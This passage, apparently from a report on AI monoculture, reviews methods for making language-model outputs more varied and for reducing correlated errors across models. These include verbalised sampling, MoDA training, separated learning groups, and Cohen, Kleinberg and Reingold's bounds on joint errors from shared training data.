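Some prompts ask for variety directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalised sampling, in which the model writes several answers with a probability for each, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The method is meant to counter typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers during training to prefer familiar ones.

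The probabilities in verbalised sampling may contribute little to variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90 per cent of the possibilities after the plain request and 69 per cent with the original prompt for verbalised sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 89 and 79 per cent. A list probably helps because the model's earlier answers remain in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

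This remedy changes the content of answers as well as their wording, but it makes outputs longer. It helps less with mistakes. If a model has learned something false, a longer list may include the truth, but the software still needs a way to identify it.

### Training that rewards varied answers

Developers can also change the model itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a training method called MoDA, in which the model answers each prompt six times, each time with an instruction that only assigns it a different role number. A second model scores the quality of each answer. An answer gets no reward for being different if its score falls below a threshold, which depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. Other answers get more reward the more they differ from the most similar of the other five, so one unusual answer can't raise the reward for five that are nearly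 the same. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching to another language.

When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. It scored 0.482 on a measure of differences in meaning, while the best earlier training method scored 0.274. The training had rewarded a very similar measure, so the count of shades is more convincing.

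Quality did not measurably decline. The average score on seven general tests, including mathematics and factual knowledge, rose by 10.3 percentage points, but the training also rewarded quality directly, which may account for the whole gain. The approach requires extra training, and the model must generate several answers when a user wants variety.

Without a role number, the model gives its standard answers. This is useful for questions with one right answer, but it means the training alone does not make separate companies' systems differ. If every company's software leaves the number out or starts with role 1, their systems will probably still act alike.

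Superficial variety, such as more shades of blue, does not make errors less alike. *PRISM* (2026) comes closer to doing so with a method that also produces variety on demand. In mathematics and programming, it kept several correct ways of solving a problem in use during training. Agents that solve problems in different ways can make different mistakes, whereas agents that only word the same approach differently will tend to fail on the same problems. Only a direct measurement of error correlation could confirm that the training makes errors less alike.

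### Separate groups that exchange results late

Derex and Boyd's partly separated groups found combinations that fully connected groups missed. Hedden and Raghavan observed a related advantage in a simpler problem. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the option with the better average result so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people may abandon it and never collect the results that would correct the mistake.

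In one condition, everyone could see all earlier results. In the others, people were split into groups and saw only their own group's results, apart from a few initial trials that everyone knew. The researchers then pooled all the results and checked whether the better option had the higher average. It did so more often when people were split into groups, and more often with many groups than with few. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that separation makes failure less likely whenever the sequence of choices is long enough.

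The drawback is that some groups keep choosing the worse option until someone pools the results. The advantage may also be small in practice, because a few people who experiment or have unusual tastes can provide the missing results even in a connected population.

Separating copies of a model into groups can correct errors that begin with early bad luck, but it is much less useful against errors in the model's weights. If every copy overlooks the same option, dividing them into ten groups will not lead any of them to try it.

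### Learning methods designed to avoid joint errors

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies what a developer can guarantee with only one set of training data. Suppose the developer trains k models for k lenders to classify applicants as qualified or unqualified. Every model has to be accurate, and it should be rare for all k to misjudge the same person. If each model had its own independent data and misjudged a given applicant with probability q, all of them would do so with probability qᵏ. For three models and q = 10 per cent, that is 0.1 per cent.

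When models share training data, retraining them on the same data does not fix errors caused by missing examples. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants belongs to a group of qualified people whom a model can learn to recognise only from an example. This group will be missing from 37 per cent of sets of 1,000 records, and all k models trained on such a set may reject everyone in the group. It takes about 4,600 records to reduce the risk of missing the group to 1 per cent, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every learning method needs extra data to reduce this kind of risk.

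Other errors depend on chance events in training, such as the random numbers with which it starts. Here, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues give a guarantee for methods whose verdict on a person rarely changes when the data change but the random numbers stay the same. If r is the probability of a changed verdict and q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √r of possible data sets, all k models are wrong together with a probability of at most

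(2q + √r)ᵏ.

With q = 10 per cent, r = 1 per cent and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, but it holds for only 90 per cent of data sets. In the other 10 per cent, all three models could be wrong, so the theorem does not guarantee that all three are wrong together less often than one model is wrong alone. With r = 0.01 per cent, the limit is 0.9 per cent and holds for 99 per cent of data sets. Such stability requires far more data, since the amount needed grows at least roughly with 1/r².

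Cohen and colleagues therefore think dividing the data is more practical in most cases. With k times as many records, each model can have its own set, and the joint error falls to qᵏ. If the number of records is fixed, each model learns from fewer and becomes less accurate. Even so, they cite a result which implies that, if the method can learn a perfect rule, two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong less often than one model trained on all the data.

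Dividing the training data is the most direct of these ways to reduce joint errors, and Bommasani and colleagues' experiment with shared and separate records supports it. But the theory covers only yes-or-no classifiers trained solely on the divided data. Two lenders that adapt the same language model to separate customer records still share everything the model learned earlier, along with any gaps in its original training data, such as a missing group of people.
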